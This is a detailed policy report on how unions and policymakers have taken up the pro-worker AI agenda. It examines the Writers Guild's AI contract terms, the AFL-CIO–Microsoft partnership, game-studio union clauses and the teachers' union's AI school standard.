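# How labour unions and policymakers have taken up the pro-worker AI agenda

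## What is the pro-worker AI agenda, and what would count as taking it up?

Pro-worker AI is artificial intelligence that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, have argued since 2023 that public policy can steer AI towards that goal. They think that without such policy, the industry will put most of its effort into automation, meaning machines or software that do tasks people did before. Over the same period, American unions have negotiated with employers over AI, and legislators have drafted bills about it. Some of this activity draws on the economists' work, but some may have arisen independently.

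The agenda grew out of a book by Acemoglu and Johnson, who later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics with James Robinson. Johnson had been chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) at the onset of the global financial crisis (The Irish Times, 2023). Autor joined them for a policy memo in September 2023 and a longer paper in February 2026.

### Technology and power

In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) argue against what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that better technology raises productivity and so automatically benefits workers. Much of the history they recount is of technologies that raised productivity without benefiting workers. Medieval windmills raised output, but the aristocracy and clergy kept the gains. Eli Whitney's cotton gin enriched enslavers and intensified slavery in the Deep South. In Equitable Growth's *In Conversation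 with Daron Acemoglu*, an interview about the book, Acemoglu said that British workers saw few gains in real income during the first eight or nine decades of the Industrial Revolution, while their hours grew longer and discipline became harsher. Between 1840 and 1900, however, UK wages rose by more than 120 percent while productivity rose by 90 percent, according to a review of the book from the IMF (2023).

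New technology had created tasks that needed workers, where earlier machines had mostly displaced them, and workers had gained enough power, through unions and the vote, to claim a share of the gains. According to this account, the same two changes occurred in the American car industry, where electrified factories made each additional worker more productive and the United Auto Workers, which struck in 1937, bargained over the proceeds. After about 1980, in the same account, both the creation of such tasks and workers' power weakened.

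The history is suggestive, but it cannot show how much either condition would do alone, because the two arrived together in both of the good periods. Acemoglu told Equitable Growth that scholars share no common interpretation of the decades after the Second World War. Still, the book gives unions a large part, and Acemoglu and Johnson put the labour movement first in their list of "countervailing powers" that could redirect technology. In *It's time to rechart the course of technology*, an excerpt from the book, they complain that innovation is unbalanced, with too much automation and surveillance and too few new tasks, though they do not want to stop automation.

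### Five kinds of technology

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), written for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution, develops this complaint into a classification. It sorts technologies into five kinds by their effect on the value of expertise and on labour's share of national income. All five raise productivity.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of human expertise | Labour's share of income | Pro-worker? |
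|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Roughly unchanged | Ambiguous |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Down | Down | No |
| Expertise-leveling | Blood oximeter | Up for entrants, perhaps down for incumbents | Up or down | Ambiguous |
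| New task-creating | Ethernet, fibre optics, occupancy sensors | Up | Up | Yes |

The reasoning starts from the idea that expertise pays when it is both needed and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn around $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000, because almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days, while learning to be a controller takes years.

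A better cable stripper lets electricians finish sooner but does not make their expertise scarcer. If the price of an installation falls faster than output rises, their wages fall too. The oximeter lets a medical technician take a reading that once needed a phlebotomist, a laboratory technician and a doctor or nurse. The technician gains, but the others' skills become less scarce and so somewhat less valuable, and no new task is created. Fibre optics required installers to know things no electrician had needed to know before. Work of that kind adds to the demand for expertise without taking it from anyone, which is why the paper calls only technology that creates new tasks unambiguously pro-worker. The effect is large over time, as more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and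 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, but the paper regards these as closer to more of the existing kind of work than to new work, because the skills were already abundant.

Their main illustration concerns aircraft mechanics, of whom the United States had 161,000 in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They imagine three AI tools:

- The Aviation Maintenance Automator directs an uncertified person through a repair by means of cameras and sensors on a hard hat, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. Airlines would then have no reason to pay for certified skill.
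- The AMT Assistant (the initials stand for the mechanics' job title) works with a trained technician. It analyses photographs and diagnostic data, recommends tests, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases. The technician can take on rarer and harder faults.
- AMT Liftoff retrains aircraft technicians to maintain spacecraft, a growing field with almost no incumbents.

The Automator removes the need for expertise from the job. The Assistant extends what a trained technician can do, but it also lets novices compete for work that once went to experienced technicians, so the paper describes it only as "much closer" to pro-worker AI. Liftoff fully meets the paper's definition, though the paper notes that such tools may be rare.

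Acemoglu and colleagues use the term "pro-worker AI" loosely. At one point they equate it with technology that creates new tasks, but elsewhere they apply the label, sometimes tentatively, to tools that mix several kinds of technology. The economist Joshua Gans objects to this looseness in *WTF is pro worker AI*. Two of their examples also suggest that the software alone may do little to determine whether a tool is pro-worker. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for custodial workers, prompts them through their tasks and checks the results by computer vision, while Amazon's Flex app manages delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the technology differs little and attribute the difference to intention. The first is meant to support workers' autonomy, and the second to monitor and control workers centrally. If so, rules about how an employer may use a tool can matter as much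 as its design, and unions can negotiate those rules.

### Why the market would undersupply it

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that profit-seeking firms may not adopt such tools, even when they would help workers produce more, because managers also care about their bargaining position. Where relations with a union are bad, automation reduces the firm's dependence on union labour and may eventually weaken the union. Even without a union, workers whose knowledge is central to a profitable product earn "rents", meaning pay above what they could get elsewhere. A manager who makes those workers replaceable can shift the rents to shareholders, which can be profitable for the firm even if total output falls.

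Developers also have incentives to favour automation. They build what customers buy, and the leading AI companies already have the expertise and business models for selling automation. Start-ups that build on those companies' platforms, or hope to sell to them, follow the same path. The economists call this path dependence. They also point to ideology. In their view, the field's highest ambition is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as machines that exceed all human capabilities, and a company that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to build tools for technicians.

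The evidence here is weaker than the theory. The authors acknowledge that there are no authoritative estimates of the split in investment and that they rely on anecdote. They also allow that pro-worker tools might simply be less profitable, though they doubt that this is the full explanation. Much of their optimism depends on AI making mistakes. They reason that an automation tool must be nearly flawless, while an assistant can be useful well short of that because an expert is there to catch the errors. In February 2026 they judged AGI to be distant, but this part of their argument weakens as AI systems become more reliable.

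### What the economists ask of government and of unions

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2023), in *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?*, proposed five federal policies:

1. Equal tax rates on employing workers and on owning equipment or algorithms.
2. New workplace safety rules to limit the surveillance of workers, perhaps with ways to raise worker voice on the direction of development.
3. More funding for research on technology that complements people.
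4. A centre of AI expertise within the government.
5. Advice from that centre on whether such technology is fit for publicly provided education and health care.

Worker voice means any arrangement that gives workers a say in the design or use of technology. The memo adds it to the second proposal as something that "could also be helpful". It favours an institutional framework for worker voice and looks to civil society to press for one. It mentions unions only as something that managers would like to avoid.

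The 2026 paper keeps the substance of all five but spreads it over more headings. Its nine directions are pro-worker AI in health care and education, AI expertise in government, targeted research grants, prize competitions like those of the defence research agency DARPA, a more even tax code, antitrust enforcement, worker voice, legal protection against "expertise theft", and looser occupational licensing. Expertise theft covers both scraping creative work and training AI on employees' own performance, so that they in effect teach their replacement. Looser licensing would let nurse practitioners, for example, do more of what doctors do. Unions might well like the protection against expertise theft, but looser licensing could divide them, since it would give some members more opportunities and expose others to competition.

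This time the economists do name labour unions, writing that they and other civil society organisations can articulate workers' needs and advocate for protective frameworks at local, state and federal level. They add that mechanisms for worker input "could prove valuable". In the official two-page summary, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026, *Building pro-worker AI*) use a stronger word, calling such mechanisms "essential". Neither version proposes collective bargaining as a way to steer AI. The book made workers' power one of two conditions for shared prosperity, but by 2026 it was one of nine policy directions, with unions in the role of advocates.

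Collective bargaining is negotiation between a union and an employer that ends in a binding contract on pay and conditions. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the federal rules for most private employers. Its *Employer union rights and obligations* says that once employees choose a union, the employer must bargain in good faith over wages, hours, safety practices and other "mandatory subjects". With a few exceptions, according to the NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees union representative*, the employer may not change any of these until the two sides reach agreement or an overall impasse. But some managerial decisions, such as subcontracting and other operational changes, may fall outside this duty, and an employer can try to present a new AI system as one of them. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, which makes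 collective bargaining its first pillar, asks Congress for clearer rights to bargain about AI, among other requests.

Union contracts cover a minority of US workers. *Workers' resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025* (McNicholas, Poydock and Shierholz, 2026) puts the number with union representation at 16.5 million. To raise that number, unions often seek neutrality agreements, in which an employer promises not to oppose its workers if they try to form a union. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, counted 64 affiliated unions representing nearly 15 million people in February 2026. It lobbies and coordinates, while its member unions generally negotiate the contracts.

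Acemoglu has gone further in conversation than in the joint papers. He told Equitable Growth that American law ties bargaining to the single establishment, which makes relations more hostile and leaves little room to discuss technology. He would prefer bargaining across a whole sector, as in the Nordic countries, so that one union might cover workers at both Starbucks and Dunkin' Donuts. He also warned that if unions only ask for higher wages, they give firms a reason to automate, so they need a say in the choice of technology as well.

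### Citation, convergence and enactment

Economists can influence unions and lawmakers in more than one way, and each needs its own evidence. Citation is the easiest to establish, because a union, legislator or agency names the economists as a source in a report, a hearing or the findings of a bill. The phrase "pro-worker" alone is weak evidence, since a union could easily have come up with it independently. A citation does not prove that the economists changed anyone's mind either, because staff may add a well-known name to a bill they had already written.

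Convergence means that a union or lawmaker reached the same aim independently. Dates are the best evidence, because a demand that a union made before 2023 cannot come from the book or the memo. Later demands require evidence of another origin, such as members' complaints or an earlier contract, and some doubt will remain because people often adopt ideas without citing a source. Influence can also run from unions to economists. When shipping containers arrived on the West Coast, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union accepted the machinery and won a restructuring of the work that, by Acemoglu's account, led to more employment and higher wages. He now cites that settlement as a model. The 2026 paper uses the example of Hollywood's screenwriters, who welcomed word processors but struck in 2023 partly over AI, to explain which kinds of automation threaten expertise.

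Enactment requires a binding contract clause, regulation or statute. Joint statements and voluntary principles do not count. A binding text can enact only part of the agenda. For example, a clause that forbids an employer to replace staff with software gives workers a voice and protects their existing expertise, but it does not expand what they can do, so it does not by itself produce pro-worker AI in the economists' sense. By Acemoglu's account, the United Auto Workers came closer in some of its past bargaining with General Motors, when new machinery arrived with new job titles and the training to fill them.

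## What have unions won on AI in their contracts?

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) won some of the first contract terms on generative AI in September 2023, after a five-month strike. The guild represents about 11,500 film and television writers (Brookings, *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI*, 2024). It negotiates with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for more than 350 producers, including the major studios, so their contract, the Minimum Basic Agreement (MBA), sets minimum terms across the industry. This is close to the sector-wide bargaining Acemoglu would like to see elsewhere in the United States, and it gave the writers a better chance than most workers of steering AI through a contract.

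### The terms of 2023

WGA East's *Summary of the 2023 WGA MBA* (2023) opens its AI section with the statement that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material", the contract's term for the stories, scripts and other writing that earn a writer a fee and perhaps a credit. The statement is a definition, not a ban on AI scripts. In the full text, which WGA (2023) published as a memorandum of agreement, the companies accept that AI is not a person and so cannot be a "writer", and that its output is therefore not literary material. A studio may still use AI to generate a script, but it may not count the software as an earlier writer when it works out what a human writer should get.

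Under the contract, AI text is not source material either. Source material is an existing work, such as a novel, that a writer adapts. Writers have a lower minimum fee for an adaptation than for an original screenplay, and they can lose "separated rights", a group of rights in original work, such as payment for sequels, that writers keep even though the studio owns the copyright. An AI draft from the studio therefore doesn't reduce the writer's fee or credit, or take away those rights. The rule covers only AI text that nobody has yet published or exploited, and the companies promised not to publish AI text to get around it.

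A studio cannot make a writer use a program such as ChatGPT to write a script, though it can require software that doesn't generate scripts, such as a plagiarism detector. A writer who wants to use AI needs the studio's consent and must follow its policies. If the studio agrees, the script counts as the writer's literary material, and the writer loses nothing by using the tool.

Companies must also disclose AI material that they give writers. In the guild's summary, this covers any material that AI generated or that incorporates AI output. The full text, which governs where the two differ, covers only AI-written material that a company gives a writer with instructions to use it as the basis for a script. A studio executive's AI-written notes on a draft might well fall outside it.

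The guild's demands included a ban on using members' scripts to train AI, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The contract gives writers no new protection against such training. It records that the law is unsettled and that each side reserves its rights, so the guild can still argue that training on writers' work is unlawful.

The summary's AI section leaves out one more term, which requires each company to meet the guild at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss how the company uses and intends to use generative AI in development and production. This gives workers a modest voice, since the guild receives information under a confidentiality agreement and can object, but has no vote.

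### An AI draft to rewrite

Several of these clauses address the fear that studios might generate scripts with AI, with writers "only being hired for polishing and rewrites", as Danny Tolli, a television writer and co-executive producer, told Brookings. In film, a rewrite pays just over a quarter of the top minimum for an original screenplay, so the change could sharply reduce many writers' incomes even if the number of assignments did not fall.

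The contract uses this case as an example. Suppose a studio making a film for $5 million or more generates a complete screenplay with AI, gives it to a writer with no other material and asks for a rewrite. In the year from May 2026, the minimum for an ordinary rewrite is $46,152, according to the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026). But because the AI draft does not count as assigned material, the studio owes the minimum for a screenplay plus a supplement for working without assigned material. AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026) put these at $103,822 and $23,077. The total, $126,899, is the minimum a writer would get for an original screenplay.

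| Job | Minimum fee, budget of $5 million or more | Minimum fee, lower budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewrite of a human writer's script | $46,152 | $30,273 |
| "Page-one" rewrite, replacing nearly all of a script | $57,500 | $31,500 |
| Rewrite of an unpublished AI screenplay | $126,899 | $61,990 |

The page-one rate was new in 2026 and applies only if the writer's own contract uses that term. On a high-budget film, the fee under the AI clause is more than double even that higher rate.

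The AI draft is also ignored when credit is assigned, so the writer who reworks it counts as the screenplay's first writer. If the studio then hires a second writer to revise the script, that writer receives the ordinary $46,152, and the first writer's version counts when the two divide the credit. The studio pays at least $173,051 for the two jobs, the same minimum it would owe if there had been no AI draft.

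Similarly, in television, a studio that supplies an AI-written story for a one-hour network drama and asks a writer for the script must pay at least the combined rate for story and script, $47,460, instead of the $31,225 rate for the script alone.

These are minimums, and established screenwriters often earn far more. A studio might still offer such a writer less than usual because a draft already exists, as long as the pay doesn't fall below the minimum. The clauses best protect writers who earn close to the minimum, who in recent years have included about half of television writers.

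They also depend on the studio hiring a writer at all. In March 2023, Variety pointed out that the guild's proposal did not address scripts written entirely by AI (quoted in Slashdot's *The Writers Guild of America Would Allow AI In Scriptwriting*). The final text does not forbid them either. In 2024 Brookings described such scripts as rudimentary, but the systems have improved a great deal since. If a studio could film an AI script without a rewrite, the fee rule would not apply.

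The staffing rules in the 2023 contract may matter more for jobs than its AI terms. Once a studio orders a television series, it must generally staff the writers' room with at least three writers for up to six episodes, five for seven to twelve, and six for thirteen or more, unless one writer writes every episode. WGA East lists these rules separately from the AI terms, and they do not mention AI or cover feature films. Yet they bear directly on the worry that a studio would use software to shrink or abolish the writers' room.

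### What the 2026 contract added

Guild members ratified the next contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to WGA East's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement with AMPTP* (2026). The contract runs for four years instead of the usual three, from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. It keeps all the AI terms of 2023 and adds a duty to notify the guild about certain licences for AI training.

The guild had gone in asking for money. Before the talks, according to The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*, it wanted writers to receive payment when AI companies used their scripts. The clause it obtained appears in the new memorandum of agreement from WGA (2026). A company must give written notice if it grants a licence that meets all of these conditions:

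- The licence goes to an outside party with no corporate affiliation to the company.
- The company receives compensation for it.
- It permits the use of scripts or other literary material covered by the contract to train a commercially available, public-facing generative AI system.
- The purpose of the training is to create new outputs.

Once notified of a licence, the guild can require the company to meet and discuss it, including "remuneration, if any". It can press for writers to get a share of the fee, and it keeps its right under federal labour law to seek information it needs to enforce the AI terms. But the clause gives it no power to block the licence, set a price or make the company pass on any of the fee. The clause also sets no deadline for the notice, so the guild might learn of a deal only after the company has signed it.

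The conditions do not cover much of what worries writers. A studio could train its own model on the old scripts of a long-running procedural and use it to draft new episodes, a possibility Brookings discusses using "Law and Order" as an example. The studio would not have to give notice because it would not be licensing the scripts to an outside company, although the guild could raise the matter at one of the twice-yearly meetings. The conditions also would not apply if an AI company copied scripts without a licence.

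The guild had other priorities in 2026, including its strained health fund. WGA (2026) projects at least $321 million in additional contributions to the fund over the life of the contract, $280 million of it new money from the companies. The guild has also pursued the training issue in court, where its western branch joined briefs in October 2026 supporting The New York Times in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI, according to WGA West's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The economists' proposed protection against "expertise theft" is also a legal one. After two rounds of bargaining, writers still have no contractual right to refuse the use of their work for AI training or to be paid for it.

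### Where the demand came from

The writers' demand is older than the economists' pro-worker campaign. John August, a screenwriter on the guild's negotiating committee who also runs a small software company, gives the fullest account in *My history with AI* (2023). He writes that a friend introduced him in August 2021 to the founder of Sudowrite, a program that rewrote and expanded prose. He was impressed and alarmed. In June 2022 he watched a data scientist and a colleague use an early OpenAI model to produce screenplay scenes. The scenes were bad, but the pair were working with a producer bound by the guild's contract, and August could not tell who would count as the writer.

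He took the question to guild staff in early July 2022. By November, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, someone had proposed adding AI to the guild's bargaining demands, and some of the committee wondered whether it was too early. A board committee of the western branch studied the issue and recommended the proposal. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Presents Pattern of Demands for Studio Contract to Members* (2023) published the list that went to members in early 2023, which included a line on regulating material produced with AI "or similar technologies". The Los Angeles Times' *Writers Guild members nearly unanimous in approving bargaining demands* (2023) reported the guild's announcement on 7 March that 98.4 percent of the 5,643 members who voted had approved the demands. The guild's negotiators put the AI proposal to the studios at the first bargaining session that month.

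Another negotiator, Greg Iwinski, recalled in /Film's *Why The WGA Won't Budge On The Issue Of Robots Writing Screenplays* that members came up at every meeting to insist that the guild raise the subject of AI. Neither he nor August credits an economist, but their accounts do not quite match. August described a committee that was ahead of its members, and both accounts may be partly right.

Acemoglu and Johnson joined the debate on 5 May, after the strike had begun and before *Power and Progress* was published. Their Los Angeles Times article, *The writers’ strike is partly about AI. They’re right to worry* (2023), called it "entirely reasonable" for writers to want AI to remain a tool under workers' control. It made four proposals, none of which concerned collective bargaining. Three of them, on research funding, surveillance and taxes, reappeared in the September memo. The fourth was for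 "data unions" of people whose images train AI.

In August they gave bargaining a larger role in an article with Austin Lentsch, a policy fellow at MIT. *The Hollywood Writers’ AI Fight Is Everyone’s Fight*, in Diplomatic Courier, applied the book's two conditions for shared prosperity, new tasks and workers' power, to Hollywood. It suggested that the writers' strike might matter more than the struggles for union recognition at Ford and General Motors. The three argued that Hollywood's writers were unusually well organised, and that if they failed, other knowledge workers would have even less chance of shaping AI.

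The guild had made its proposal almost five months earlier. The articles may have helped the writers' public case, and Acemoglu had published on automation for years, so some indirect influence is possible. But the dates and the negotiators' accounts both suggest that the guild and the economists reached similar positions independently, and that, if anything, the economists took an example from the guild.

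### Pay, credit and consent

The economists define pro-worker AI as AI that expands what workers can do, and their favoured comparison is with car factories. American carmaking grew from a few thousand workers in 1899 to more than 400,000 in 1929, and Diplomatic Courier's article attributes much of that growth to new work in maintenance, materials and coordination. By contrast, the writers' AI terms create no new job titles, offer no training in AI tools and do not oblige studios to develop any. The contract does fund training for writers who want to run a series, rising to $275,000 a year, but that programme dates from 2004 and is unrelated to AI.

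The clauses protect pay, credit and consent. They may still affect the direction of technology indirectly, by weakening one motive for automation that the economists describe, which is to shift income from workers to shareholders. A studio that must pay $126,899 with or without an AI draft cannot save money by paying only the rewrite fee. It therefore has somewhat more reason to want tools that improve the script, though it may not want any tools at all.

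Some writers would welcome such tools in principle. Raphael Bob-Waksberg, who created "BoJack Horseman", told Brookings that he would be interested in AI in the hands of artists but did not trust the companies to use it that way. Even a tool that writers choose freely might not be pro-worker for all of them. The Brookings study cites an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser in which generative AI improved the work of less creative writers and did little for the most creative. Under the economists' classification, this is expertise-leveling technology, whose effect on workers is ambiguous.

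### Effects and reach

There is little evidence on how well the terms have worked, and most of it comes from the guild. Before the 2026 talks, its negotiators said that the protections "have held up" and that studios were not trying to replace writers with AI, according to The A.V. Club. The negotiators have an obvious interest in saying so, but they also had a reason to complain if studios were breaking the rules. Studios may have held back for reasons other than the contract, such as doubt about whether they could copyright an AI script. Employment figures would not show whether the protections worked, because the industry has been shrinking for reasons that include the end of the streaming boom.

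The contract is also weak evidence of how common such terms are elsewhere. Few workers have the writers' combination of scarce skills, a strong union and an industry-wide agreement. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and many of the knowledge workers whom Acemoglu, Johnson and Lentsch hoped the strike would help have no union contract that could include an AI clause.

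## What did the AFL-CIO's partnership with Microsoft deliver?

On 11 December 2023, less than three months after the screenwriters won their AI terms, the AFL-CIO and Microsoft announced an AI partnership that they called the first of its kind between a labour organisation and a technology company. The screenwriters had bargained over how studios may use AI, whereas this deal offered unions a part in developing it, which is closer to the economists' idea of steering the technology. But the partners made mostly vague promises and have published little about what followed.

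### Four promises

The joint announcement, as Microsoft (2023) published it, contains four commitments:

- **Education.** Microsoft's experts would teach labour leaders and workers about AI, starting in the winter of 2024. Workshops for particular occupations would run from 2024 through 2026.
- **Feedback.** Microsoft would host "labor summits", where union leaders and workers would meet its AI developers and help design "worker-centered technology".
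- **Policy.** The partners would propose and support policies on skills and economic support for workers, including more registered apprenticeships and funding for career and technical education.
- **Neutrality.** Microsoft agreed to a neutrality framework for future organising by the AFL-CIO's member unions.

Both partners also accepted that AI can enhance jobs "if used to augment work rather than diminish workers' agency and responsibilities". This condition is looser than the economists' definition of pro-worker AI, because a tool that only speeds up existing work could count as augmenting it.

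The announcement sets no target for the number of people trained, offers no job security and does not oblige Microsoft to act on what workers tell it. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, Smith said at the launch that he could not promise AI would displace no jobs, but he said it would also create new ones. The neutrality framework was more concrete. The CHRO Association, an employers' group, thought it was perhaps the broadest such pledge by a major American company.

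### Where the deal came from

Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, told Brady (2026), in *Can unions power the AI economy?*, that the deal came about after she met Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and they found common ground on preparing workers for new technology. Ten days before the announcement, she had made the case for such deals in a speech for a Harvard conference, *AFL-CIO President Shuler's Remarks Drafted for Delivery* (Shuler, 2023). She urged companies to bring workers in while they are still researching a technology, and said she had seen the idea of collaborating on new technology come up "again and again" in her own union, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW).

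Microsoft had its own reasons to work with unions. It softened its approach to them in 2022, when it needed regulators to approve its $68.7 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. GeekWire, a technology news site, noted that friendlier relations could also help Microsoft with politicians who favour organised labour.

None of these accounts credits Acemoglu, Autor or Johnson. Their policy memo appeared three months before the deal, so some influence is possible, but Shuler traces her argument to union experience. MIT Sloan describes an event on pro-worker AI in which both Acemoglu and a Microsoft researcher, Zana Buçinca, took part, but it was held well after 2023. The economists and the partners in the deal seem to have reached similar ideas independently.

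### Training, summits and policy

Microsoft held a two-day AI Labor Summit at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington, in 2024. According to GeekWire, union leaders representing teachers, electrical workers, public employees, communications workers, nurses and entertainers attended. The press could not attend. A blog history, *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), found no public announcement by the AFT or Microsoft of the summits due in the winter of 2023–24. There seems to be no public record of any later summit.

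Smith gave GeekWire one early example of how unions' feedback would influence products. Microsoft was working with the AFT to automate basic tasks for teachers, such as turning Word documents into PowerPoint presentations, so they could spend more time with children. This automates a chore and creates no new expertise, though it might well improve a teacher's day. Shuler raised a harder problem, which is that AI and automation can lead hospitals to give each nurse more patients. Microsoft could not solve that through software design alone, because hospitals decide how many nurses to employ. There seems to be no public list of product changes that came from the partnership.

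The only substantial training figure comes from a separate arrangement with North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 construction unions. Microsoft (2026) reported in April that 1,500 instructors had already been trained under it, and announced free online AI courses for construction workers. The instructors could pass on what they learned to many apprentices, but the "millions" cited for the courses refers to their potential audience, not to people who have taken them. The AFL-CIO and Microsoft do not appear to have published a training total for their own partnership, or a list of the workshops promised through 2026.

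Shuler told Brady that the two organisations still work together on training and on policies for responsible AI. She did not name any bill they had jointly backed. The AFL-CIO also has its own legislative programme.

### Neutrality and the game studios

Neutrality has had clearer results, but mostly because of an earlier agreement. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) had already negotiated neutrality for workers at Activision and ZeniMax, another game company that Microsoft owns. In January 2023, eleven months before the AFL-CIO partnership, Microsoft recognised a union of about 300 ZeniMax quality assurance workers, who test games for faults. When the ZeniMax workers ratified their first contract in June 2025, CWA counted more than 2,000 Microsoft game workers who had joined under neutrality.

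The AFL-CIO framework extended the principle to other unions and parts of the company. But GeekWire reported in 2024 that unions had yet to take hold among Microsoft's American engineers and corporate staff. The first three union contracts at Microsoft companies were all at game studios.

At ZeniMax, neutrality led to an enforceable agreement on AI. The union announced the tentative terms, which cover 376 workers, including 77 contractors, on the same day as the AFL-CIO partnership. According to CWA, ZeniMax committed to using AI in ways that "augment human ingenuity and capacities". It must notify the union when AI may affect members' work and, if the union asks, bargain over the effects. The company also accepted six principles that require its use of AI to be fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent, and accountable.

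If ZeniMax wanted software that finds faults in games automatically, it could still adopt it, but it would have to notify the union and, on request, negotiate what would happen to the testers. The clause removes some of the legal doubt about bargaining over new systems. The duty to give notice is probably easier to enforce than the promise to augment workers, because the two sides could disagree about whether a given tool augments them.

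The contract workers ratified in 2025 kept protections on AI, as Engadget's *ZeniMax and Microsoft ratify union agreement* (2025) reported. A later contract covers more than 60 quality assurance workers at Blizzard. CWA's *Nothing Stops a Blizzard* lists stronger rules on AI and recall rights among the contract's terms. Recall rights generally give laid-off workers a claim to return when jobs reopen.

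These clauses put part of the pro-worker aim into binding contracts. But the union presents them as an application of its own AI principles, published that December, and its president, Claude Cummings Jr., has used the slogan "augment, not automate", according to CWA. As with the screenwriters, the evidence suggests that the union reached the aim independently.

### From teacher training to a school standard

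The AFT has gone further with AI companies than most unions. In the 2023 announcement, Microsoft promised only to explore working with the AFT on career and technical education. In July 2025 the AFT and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers, founded the National Academy for AI Instruction with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy offers free training to all 1.8 million AFT members, according to Education International's *Union-powered National Academy for AI Instruction* (2025). The companies are backing it with $23 million over five years, and K-12 Dive reports a goal of training more than 400,000 teachers by 2030.

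In September 2026 the National Academy for AI Instruction and Microsoft signed a legally binding agreement on AI in schools. The academy's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) sets out ten principles, mainly about data and student safety. Microsoft may not train AI models on students' or educators' data, except to improve specific safety and security functions. It may not sell the data or use it for advertising, and it must report breaches within 72 hours. The standard also bans AI companions that foster emotional dependency.

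Teachers gain some protection as workers. The ban on training covers their prompts and uploaded files, so Microsoft could not use a teacher's lesson plans to build a model that writes lesson plans. Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a form of this protection against "expertise theft", and screenwriters have failed to win anything similar. The agreement also bars keystroke logging unless a school district approves it in writing, and it requires that people have a meaningful chance to review AI decisions. But the data belongs to the district, not the teacher, and none of the ten principles limits job cuts or class sizes. The agreement also excludes general-purpose products, so it might not protect a teacher who writes a lesson plan in an ordinary office program.

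Districts and the academy can each enforce the terms. A district that puts them into its own Microsoft contract can end that contract or seek damages after a serious breach. The academy can publicly expel Microsoft from the standard, but only after giving it time to fix the problem. Smith said the protections would reach every district from 1 November, whether or not the district acted (Gioino, 2026, *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*), but the signed text only has Microsoft offer the terms to districts on request. The agreement runs for two years, and Microsoft can leave with 60 days' notice, although the ban on training on data already covered is permanent.

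Outside auditors must certify Microsoft's security and privacy systems and its management of AI, but the company does not expect to obtain the AI certificate for its education products until the end of 2027. Another weakness is that Microsoft may use de-identified usage data to improve products, though not to train generative models. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, points to research in which AI re-identified people by combining details from supposedly anonymous data.

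Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said Microsoft's terms went "above and beyond" the law and would spare districts from negotiating alone (Gecker, 2026, *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students*). OpenAI and Anthropic were then discussing similar agreements with the AFT, while Google, the dominant supplier of education technology, had not said whether it would follow.

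Fairplay, a non-profit that campaigns against marketing to children, welcomed the protections but objected that they do not address the main question of whether students should use AI products in school at all. Its executive director, Josh Golin, saw no evidence that the products teach children effectively, and Fairplay wants schools to pause generative AI for five years. In *Statement on AFT/UFT Deal with Microsoft* (Verghese, 2026), Golin also warned that schools are unable to enforce such a contract and that legislators might think they no longer need to act. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the New York City affiliate, seems to share some of this caution. He helped announce the standard but supports the city's one-year ban on AI for younger students.

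The World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten's AI "safety standard" is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026) attacks the agreement from the left because Microsoft funds the union's academy. The funding gives the union a reason to keep good relations with companies whose products some of its members may want to keep out of the classroom. It does not make the agreement's terms weak, and Laird's judgement suggests that they are not.

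### Job cuts at Microsoft

Microsoft was shrinking its workforce while it was making agreements with unions. In July 2026 it announced about 4,800 job cuts as it reorganised around AI. The company said AI was changing work but that the jobs were "not being replaced by AI" (Betz, 2026, *Microsoft cuts 4,800 positions, insists jobs 'not being replaced by AI'*). Outsiders cannot easily check this claim. AI could also contribute to job cuts without taking over anyone's tasks, for example if a company cut staff to pay for data centres.

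That autumn Microsoft offered voluntary exits to about 60,000 employees in four countries, more than a quarter of its workforce. The offer drew attention to an open letter from "concerned Microsoft workers". According to Kanchwala's *'Working Here Is Joyless & Demoralising'*, the workers complain that managers push them to use AI in almost every part of their jobs, often with little training, and that they spend time correcting its poor output. They also cite the risk that AI will replace them. They want a say in how the company builds and uses AI, and an end to rewards and reprimands tied to using it.

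The 2023 partnership contained no promise about jobs, so the cuts do not break it. But the employees are asking for much the same influence over AI that Microsoft offered to the AFL-CIO's members. A letter cannot show how many of their colleagues agree. Those who do could form a union under the neutrality framework and bargain for a clause like the one the ZeniMax testers have.

### Why unions disagree about working with AI companies

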